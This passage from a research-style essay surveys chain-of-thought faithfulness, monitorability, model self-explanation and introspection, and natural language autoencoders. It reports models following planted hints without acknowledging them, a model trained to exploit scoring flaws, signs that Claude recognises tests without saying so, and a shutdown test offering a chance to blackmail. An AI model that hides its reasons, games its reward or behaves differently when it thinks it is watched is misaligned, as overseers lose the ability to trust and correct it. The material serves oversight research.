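where $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the reasoning written without it, $c_h$ is the reasoning written with it, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with the ordinary reasoning and 0.4 with the reasoning written under the hint. The text alone has then added 0.3, even if the words "a professor thinks the answer is B" appear nowhere in it. For a hint of that kind, the effect was above zero in all three small models and all three sets of questions. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this can happen: reasoning involves many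 choices between plausible steps, and a hint can tip those choices without leaving a gap in the logic.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in data fields or visual marks. Only 36% of the passages flagged by their detection program mentioned the hint, and the program found only 31% of all the passages that mentioned it. They repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's vocabulary and reached the same conclusions.

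An unmentioned hint does not mean that the rest of the text is false or played no part in the answer. But whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing Alice's loan after a page of sensible reasoning about her income, but would have recommended approval without a note in the file saying that the branch manager disliked the application. The reasoning about her income may well have been part of the computation. But it does not explain why she was refused, and it would not help her much that one of 16 other versions of the reasoning might have mentioned the manager.

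### Reasoning about pictures

The newest tests of this kind remove part of the input instead of adding a hint. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) covers eight downloadable models that answer questions about images. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the possible answers. They also checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention objects with a large effect more often than objects with a small one.

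The models mentioned influential evidence only slightly more often than other evidence. On a scale where 0 means that mentioning evidence is unrelated to its effect on the answer and 1 is a perfect match, reasoning written before the answer scored an average of 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.30 and 0.26, and scored higher for every model on both datasets. This is surprising, because only text written before the answer can help produce it. Evidently, writing the reasoning first does not ensure that it names the evidence that affected the answer.

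Part of the difference may be noise. For one model, the researchers passed 500 pictures through the same editor without removing anything. This shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When the model answered first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. So more than half of the measured shift in the reasoning-first condition might have nothing to do with the object, and that much noise would tend to lower the score. The researchers also switched off the models' trained reasoning where they could and told them to think step by step instead, so the result may not carry over to models that reason at length by default.

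The same study shows that a test can easily make a model's explanations look better than they are. A simpler yes-or-no version counts a failure only if removing an object flips the answer and no explanation mentions that object. It gave average scores of about 0.9 or higher under both conditions, but removing one object rarely flips an answer, so most explanations could not have been counted as failures.

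### Tasks that cannot be done silently

Most planted hints are very easy to use. A model that reads "a professor thinks the answer is (A)" can choose (A) without writing out any reasoning, so the hint need not appear in the text. Several researchers have therefore argued that such tests reveal little about written reasoning on tasks too hard to do without it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this. METR gave three models competition-style mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher. In one, an email described a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left, and said that adding 4 to the riddle's solution gives the target answer. The pasta was originally 11 inches long, so the answer is 15. A model that solved one of these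 problems when given a clue had almost certainly used the clue.

METR scored the reasoning by two standards. Under the strict one, the text had to state that the model had used the clue, and models often failed this even when the clues were complicated. Under the relaxed one, the text only had to show every major step from the clue to the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without reasoning in writing, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly failed both standards, and it was not certain of those.

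Emmons and colleagues (2025), working in parallel at Google DeepMind, reached a similar result. They distinguished between reasoning as *rationalisation*, which justifies an answer the model could have given anyway, and reasoning as *computation*, which the model needs to reach its answer. The Gemini models they tested often followed simple hints without mentioning them. The models rarely followed hints that required calculation, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation in their reasoning.

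Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using 60 questions for each. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than they would have picked that answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. It was never more than 5 points with a hint that required calculation. That hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the remainder is 2, so the hinted answer is C. Dhoot and Hao say they cannot tell whether models ignored the harder hints because they could not decipher them or for some other reason.

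These experiments are artificial. METR had to tell its models forcefully to use the clues, because otherwise Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That instruction may also have led the models to mention the clues more often. Which tasks are hard also varies by model. In Dhoot and Hao's study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything down, but most of the other models could not. Later models may not need to write out their working on tasks where today's models do.

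Still, the reply to the hint experiments seems largely correct. It implies that a chain of thought is more dependable for long proofs and complicated plans than for simple influences on an answer. METR's examples of behaviours simple enough to leave no trace in the text include taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV and telling users what they want to hear. A chain of thought is therefore least dependable for someone who suspects that a model rejected her because of her ethnicity, since that influence could act in a single step.

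### Faithfulness and monitorability

METR's relaxed standard raises the different question of whether someone who reads the reasoning can work out what the model is doing, even if the text is inaccurate. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought, and the property might be whether the system used a hint or cheated on a programming task.

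Written reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. In an example that METR invented, the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can still see that the model is not solving the original problem. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, reasoning and answer from each run, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still identified 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was so easy that the model often did not acknowledge it in its reasoning.

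OpenAI's score multiplies two such rates together. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it clears. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear no innocent cases, and one that flipped a coin would score 0.25.

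OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changes one thing in the model's situation and tests whether a monitor can detect why the behaviour changed. The second uses problems with only a few possible solutions and tests whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The third tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the outcome, such as cheating. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it required more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

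Monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, which fits METR's view of simple behaviours. OpenAI found that further training by reward did little harm to monitorability, but it examined only two training runs and warned that much larger ones might give different results. It also cautioned that the tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well monitoring works in ordinary use.

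Monitorability is a more practical goal than faithfulness for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour, because a monitor only has to be right about one property. It is much less useful to someone who wants an explanation. A monitor can establish that a model used a hint without showing how the hint led to the answer, and it can miss any influence that nobody thought to check for. Successful prediction also doesn't require the written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied to a model's activations before it wrote anything predicted hint use as well as a monitor that read all the reasoning.

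### A property that developers are asked to preserve

In July 2025, around 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak et al.). According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and consider monitorability alongside ability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

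The position paper treats readable reasoning as a side effect of how developers currently build models, one that later designs might not have. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The position paper asked developers to publish unwelcome results like this one, which also means that results from 2025 models cannot replace tests of new ones.

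### When users see only a summary

Most people who use these models never see the chain of thought. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models show outside users a summary instead. When OpenAI compared its own models with other companies' models, it used three that show the full text: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1.

A summary of a chain of thought describes the reasoning but is no longer part of it, because the model computed its answer from the original text. Suppose the model answering the television question had written, "The answer key in the file says 7.2%. Let me check: 24% of 30% is 7.2%, good." A summary might read, "Calculated 24% of 30%." This would be true but would omit the answer key. An outsider with only the summary could not tell whether the omission came from the model or the summary, and could not repeat Lanham and colleagues' experiments,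 which require cutting or altering the original text.

The final answer does not make up for the loss. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. He concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, since answers are shorter and a keyword search counts any mention, whatever its role. OpenAI found something similar when it asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The written reasoning behind the replies helped a monitor considerably more than the replies did.

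The developer can read all of a model's written reasoning and so gets most of the benefit from it, while an auditor or user who sees only a summary has to take it on trust. A user can still check the steps the summary contains. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, which is a good reason to accept the answer whether or not the model reached it that way.

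## Can a model explain its answer when asked afterwards?

A user who cannot see a model's written reasoning can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The model's reply is called a *self-explanation*. Self-explanations help an observer predict what the model will answer to similar questions, but another model's explanation of the same answer helps almost as much. Models have so far been inconsistent at reporting on their own internal states.

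When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model receives the whole conversation, including the new question, and generates text as it would for any other question. Its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, so traces of the original computation may still be available, but the model doesn't have to use them. If it recommended refusing a loan, for example, it could write a convincing explanation using only the loan file and general knowledge of why banks refuse people. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably did something similar when it described adding by carrying the 1.

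Training puts little pressure on models to explain their answers more accurately. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training teaches a model about the outside world but never rewards it for correctly predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In other experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Nisbett and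 Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from shared ideas about what usually influences a choice, without observing what influenced their own.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the first experiment on what they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

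Like the shoppers, a language model can easily give plausible reasons without access to the real ones. But a shopper who is wrong about why she chose the stockings still knows a good deal about her own tastes from years of living with her choices, whereas a model doesn't learn from its past answers unless developers train it on them. Researchers can also test a model in ways they can't test a shopper, by asking it the same question thousands of times with one detail changed and by altering its activations while it replies. The psychological research is therefore a good reason to test models' self-explanations, but we can't use it to predict the results.

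### Simulatability as a test

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant and explains that she has lived at her address for less than two years. An observer who sees only her file and the refusal correctly predicts the model's decisions on seven of ten similar files. After also reading the explanation, the observer gets eight right.

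The gain is one file in ten. But only three predictions were wrong to begin with, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.7}{1 - 0.7} \approx 0.33$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. A value of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

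This test shows whether an explanation gives the model's criteria for deciding, but it reveals little about the mechanism. For example, an observer who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would predict its sums perfectly, even if the model used a different method.

### The positive case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied the test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit someone. The researchers paired each question with a real case from the same dataset that usually differed in one or two details, making 7,000 pairs. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers.

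Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions on average. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen family, but the researchers found no clear trend among the commercial models. The average gain was 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

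In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at stake, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. That label may be a little harsh, because the count does not require any observer to have been right *without* the explanation, so it probably includes some cases that were simply hard to predict. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the paired cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. The researchers take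 this as a sign that models struggle to put complicated criteria into words, rather than that they hide social bias. However, this result is an average over ordinary cases, so it does not rule out bias in a particular decision.

Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's criteria. The observers expected a different answer too often when a detail changed. When the model repeated its answer, observers who had not seen the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Seeing the explanation cut this error by roughly a third to a half. Any paragraph defending the original answer might have had some of this effect.

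The researchers tested that possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
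| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models explained themselves better than other models could, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But the table also shows that an outsider's explanation delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could supply the participants' reasons. A model could have the remaining advantage without inspecting its own computation. If it gives unusual weight to cholesterol when it diagnoses heart disease, it will probably also mention cholesterol when it writes about heart disease, because the same learned associations produce both texts.

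Two details of the design limit what the result shows about explanations given afterwards. The researchers randomized whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some explanations could have shaped the answer. All the model families except Gemma also wrote out reasoning before they replied and could draw on it. Gemma's advantage was smaller but still positive, which suggests that the advantage does not come only from this reasoning.

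### When models describe what would change their answer

A counterfactual explanation is a stricter test, because rerunning the model on the changed input can prove the explanation wrong. It would be convenient if a model could write such explanations itself.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, on tasks with only two to four variables. The tasks were small enough to give a model every possible case and map exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would have been different.

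The altered cases nearly always changed the answer, but they changed more than was necessary. When asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, o3 responded in 46% of cases with the largest house the task allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors). When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the share of altered cases that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 15% of the time.

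Alice's case shows why both errors matter. If a model required two years at one address, the explanation "With twenty years at your address, I would have approved the loan" would be true but useless. An explanation that gave eighteen months instead would be false, and an applicant who reapplied after reaching eighteen months would be refused again.

The models may have failed because they did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, one DeepSeek model never tried to do so, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Explicit instructions to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Weak arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 never made a mistake when it had to pick the closest of four cases. Erratic answers do not explain them either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, where 91% of the failed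 counterfactuals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

These failures don't contradict the positive case. An explanation can help an observer by correctly naming blood pressure as important, even if it doesn't identify the level at which the answer would change. For refusal letters, the model's own guess should therefore be at most a starting point for a software search.

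### Do models know anything that an outsider does not?

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for the special way people know their own mental states. You know that you are hungry, for example, without having to observe your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an apparent case in a language model. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Later work showed that the model inferred the temperature from the style of the text it had just written, and that a different model shown the same text could guess it just as well.

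The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, contrasts this with a study by Song and colleagues, who found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The overview calls the evidence as a whole mixed.

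Even Binder's result may show little about a model's ability to explain its answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its own answer by simulating it, in effect answering the hypothetical question. It could do this without knowing why it would give that answer, just as someone can know that she would pick the right-hand stockings without knowing why.

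More recent results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims to find evidence of privileged access by asking about a model's arbitrary preferences, which cannot be worked out from general knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' self-reports are largely generic. On its measure of fit, models' predictions about themselves scored 0.27 against their own behaviour and 0.25 against the behaviour of other models. If the predictions came from introspection, they should fit the models' own behaviour much better than that of other models.

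### Injected concepts

All these studies compare what a model says with what it does. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first reported in 2025) instead compared the model's statements with internal states he had planted in it, so that he knew the right answer.

He recorded a model's activations while it processed a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern while it processed a new question, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. If it had written the word first, it could have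 inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the most favourable layer and strength. Production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied having an injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept correctly. The model's remarks about how the thought felt may have been embellishment.

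Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the switched photographs. He inserted the word "bread" out of place in the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to its activations at an earlier point, it answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, not only on the visible text. This is evidence that self-explanations can draw on the computation behind an answer, but the setting was artificial, and Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail to do this.

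### Noticing that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large downloadable models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Again, neither reported an injection when there was none. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 75% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

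Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect *that* something is unusual without detecting *what* it is, and then fill in the content with a common, concrete word. They note that this resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Their controls also give some reason for caution about the detection itself. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general readiness to say yes does not seem to fully explain its reports.

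Singh and colleagues doubt that this is awareness of an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activations were not modified. Four downloadable models often reported these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They could not test the Claude models because outsiders cannot modify them. They also re-examined earlier studies in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that a simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well.

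Singh and colleagues use a strict definition of introspection, which requires a model to represent its own states *as* its own states. For a reader who wants an explanation, it would be enough if the report reliably depended on what produced the answer and described it correctly. The "apple" result is the more serious problem by this standard, because a model that can detect only that something unusual has happened cannot explain why it refused a loan.

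### Training models to report on themselves

These abilities may be weak because nobody has trained models for them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who used light additional training to raise the detection rate for injected concepts to as much as 95.5%. The trained models correctly named concepts absent from the training 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model a trick for one task rather than reveal a general capacity.

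Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to explaining a decision. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for each consideration, then asked the models how much each consideration counted. The models reported the weights accurately, and they could not have worked them out from general knowledge because the weights were random. Singh and colleagues say that the experiment had strong controls, but that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

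That distinction hardly matters to someone who has been refused a loan, provided that the stored knowledge is correct and governs the decision in question. Checking whether a model's explanation is correct is the harder problem. Plunkett and colleagues could check against weights they had chosen, and Rivera and Africa against a concept they had injected. No one knows the correct explanation for an ordinary reply from a commercial chatbot, so a developer who trained a model to explain itself would have to hope that honesty on the checkable cases carried over to the rest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest using their simulatability score as a training target, which would at least reward explanations that predict behaviour.

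### Judging self-explanations by what people can do with them

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues regard self-explanations as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They doubt the usual tests, partly because a model can change its answer when someone removes a comma. They propose putting more emphasis on whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps people make better decisions and take effective action. For example, a model might put a technical explanation into words a layperson can follow, or set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

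Herrewijnen and colleagues make their proposal in an opinion paper. They cite existing systems that put technical explanations into plain language, but they did not build or test anything. They also partly acknowledge a weakness in the proposal. They accept that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability depends on faithfulness, which they say current methods cannot measure properly.

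The doctor in the example largely avoids this difficulty, because the doctor can check each piece of evidence against the patient's records without knowing whether it influenced the model. But the explanation is then an argument about the patient, and even an excellent one leaves open why the model gave its answer. Alice, however, asked what decided her case, and she would not learn from a persuasive argument for refusing her that the software had read a blank as zero.

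## Can internal states be translated directly into plain language?

Researchers can record a model's activations and have a second model describe them in words, instead of asking the first model to explain itself. Such descriptions have helped Anthropic find faulty training data, and they suggest that a model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. But most of the specific details in them are false. Training also rewards the second model for descriptions that identify an activation, even if they are wrong about what the activation does.

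### Labels for neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of what neurons respond to. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron of the older GPT-2 was highly active and wrote a short label for it. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity at each word of a passage. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's real activity, the higher the label scored. Researchers later labelled the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way.

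A high score shows that a label predicts when a neuron is active, at least in text like the test passages. Suppose a neuron responds to French place names, but the test passages mention these only in wine reviews. The label "wine" would score well on those passages but fail to predict that the neuron responds to a French railway timetable. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

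### Oracles that answer questions

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training it requires examples with known answers. In one example, a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation but not the text, and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user by presenting paradoxes.

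Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When the researchers asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle also produced a made-up explanation that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The oracles had minimal training, so better ones may make fewer such mistakes. But any question gives an oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation.

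### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) requires neither questions nor known answers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a list of features, whereas an NLA rebuilds it from a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained NLAs for three Claude models as follows:

1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
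2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description without seeing the original text.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and produces an activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its activation closer to the original. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

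The quantity that training tries to reduce is the average squared error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

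An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would need to notice to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the descriptions. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

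The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in English. The descriptions might still have contained a hidden code, so the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which suggests the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

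### Tracing faults with an NLA

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across the five conversations they examined, each of which switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

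This persistence led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This supports the diagnosis well because the search did not depend on the NLA being right, but only retraining without the examples would prove that they caused the fault.

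In the rigged-tool case, the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the tool returned 492. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question, where the attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" already active. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing fits that conclusion, but the attribution graph supports only the account of where 491 came from.

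### Editing a description to change the output

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the effect on the model. They used this method to switch Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in about half their attempts. In the description of the activation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation.

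When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer seems to explain at least part of the failure on the larger model.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. In the system prompt, the researchers told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Changing the activation at random had less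 effect. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in simulated situations, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in one such run its written reasoning contained no suggestion that the situation was a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

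To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses. They counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports these results:

| Source of the responses | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
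| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Less than 1% |

Claude never mentioned being tested in the destructive-coding responses. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude's own text never referred to a test. The measure fell, or at least did not rise, when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It rose and fell as expected when they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested.

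These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they do not measure how often Claude recognises a test. Sampling a different number of tokens would have given different figures. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of responses in which Claude openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

One reason for sampling is that the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal that a model had invented a result, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder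 to recover, because the clearest trace of the word was at a single point.

### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help an auditor. They used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring program. The model had learned of 52 supposed flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and it acted on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind such habits.

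Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. When auditors could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented study, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

It is also uncertain whether the NLA derived the motive from the activations. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned from the same documents and might have produced the Oxford study from memory. The description would help an auditor either way, but if it came from memory, it would show what the model had learned without showing that this knowledge was active when the model added the chocolate.

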